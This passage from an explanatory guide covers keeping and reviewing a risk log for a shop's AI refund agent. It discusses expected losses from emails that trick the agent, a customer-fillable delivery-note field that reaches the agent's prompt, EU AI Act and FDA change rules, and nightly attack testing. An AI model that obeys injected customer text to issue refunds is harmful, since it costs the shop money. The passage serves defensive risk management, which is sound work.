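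| Expected loss, top of range | 900 euros a quarter | 22,500 euros a quarter |

The same 4.5 successful attacks at the top of the range could now cost 22,500 euros, although the agent is no easier to fool. That figure assumes every attacker has placed a 5,000-euro order, which few will have done, but even the best guess exceeds the 1,000 euros a quarter that the head of support systems may accept.

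The finance director approves the new model but rejects the new limit. The log records both decisions, with the date and her reasons. She is willing to reconsider a limit of 5,000 euros for goods that the warehouse has already scanned as returned, since that check would work regardless of what the model read in an email. If the shop had treated the two changes as a single upgrade, she would have had to accept or reject both.

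### Closing an entry

The team may close an entry once the event it describes can no longer happen in the current configuration and someone other than the person who made the repair has confirmed this on the live system. A year without incidents isn't enough to close an entry, and neither is a test that finds no failures. Accepting a risk doesn't close its entry either, because the shop still bears the risk.

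The team could close R-08 if engineers stopped putting delivery notes into the agent's prompt and a test confirmed the change. In the test, a colleague places an order with a distinctive note, writes to the agent about the order, and checks in the logs that the note never reached the model. The team then closes R-08 and records what would reopen it, such as any new field in the prompt that customers can fill in. R-10 has to stay open because the agent still misreads empty results, and only one check in the payment system prevents a second refund.

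In December 2024, Anthropic engineers found that their software occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. Removing a safeguard should therefore reopen every log entry that ever relied on it, including closed ones, which is possible only if the log keeps closed entries with their numbers, evidence and links.

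### Planned changes under EU and US rules

The EU's AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems once those rules start to apply. Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring. They must actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers must also write a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

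After a "substantial modification", a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, as well as a review. Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties.

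If a benefits office lets an agent that drafts replies also revoke people's payments, the agent's purpose has clearly changed. A new model version is harder to judge, because the Act gives no number for how much worse a system must perform before its compliance is "affected". The provider would have to argue from tests made before and after the change, which is one more reason to test the old version while it still exists. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in the original assessment.

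The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a more developed version of this idea to medical devices. Under a law of December 2022, it can approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In its guidance for AI, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and state the accuracy it must reach. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release that update without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules.

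The shop could write such a plan for model updates, naming the tests, the largest rise in attack success it will tolerate, and the person who can order a return to the old version. "No significant difference" would be a bad criterion, because a test with only ten emails would nearly always meet it. Setting the criteria early also makes it harder to approve, as OpenAI did, an update that users like but testers distrust. But a plan covers only the changes that somebody foresaw, and hardly anyone would have listed a compiler bug.

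### How often to retest

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should replace periodic audits with continuous, automated checks. It points out that audit evidence can become inaccurate if the system changes before the auditor reads it, and that collecting it by hand typically takes more than 100 hours of work. This is a concept paper, and several of its authors work for consultancies or AI companies. The checks it describes mostly read settings. At the shop, they could confirm every minute that the filter is on, but somebody would still have to attack the agent to learn whether the filter works.

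Constant testing has drawbacks. If the shop makes 20 harmless changes a month and runs one comparison after each, at the 5% significance level, about one of them will appear to have made the agent safer or more vulnerable, and somebody will have to investigate it. Running several tests per change will produce several false alarms, and staff will learn to ignore them. Engineers who see the same test emails every day may also tune the agent to them.

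Scheduled reviews take less work and are easier to plan, but with a review every three months, a harmful change goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average. The three Claude Code changes all began and ended between 4 March and 20 April, so a team that held its reviews on 1 March and 1 June could have missed all three.

The shop can match the effort to the change. A new line in the agent's instructions gets a short automated test of the log entries it affects. A new model, permission or safeguard gets the full procedure. To catch changes the supplier doesn't announce, the team sends 50 emails to the live model every night, drawn from a large private set, with payments simulated. If faults strike requests at random, one that spoiled 16% of replies would almost certainly show up the same night, and one that spoiled 0.8% would show up on about one night in three. A rise in attack success from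 1% to 3% would take about two weeks of results to detect reliably.

The quarterly review then only needs to cover changes outside the system, such as new attack tools and new kinds of customer. Reviewers are also likely to notice if an entry's owner has left the company.
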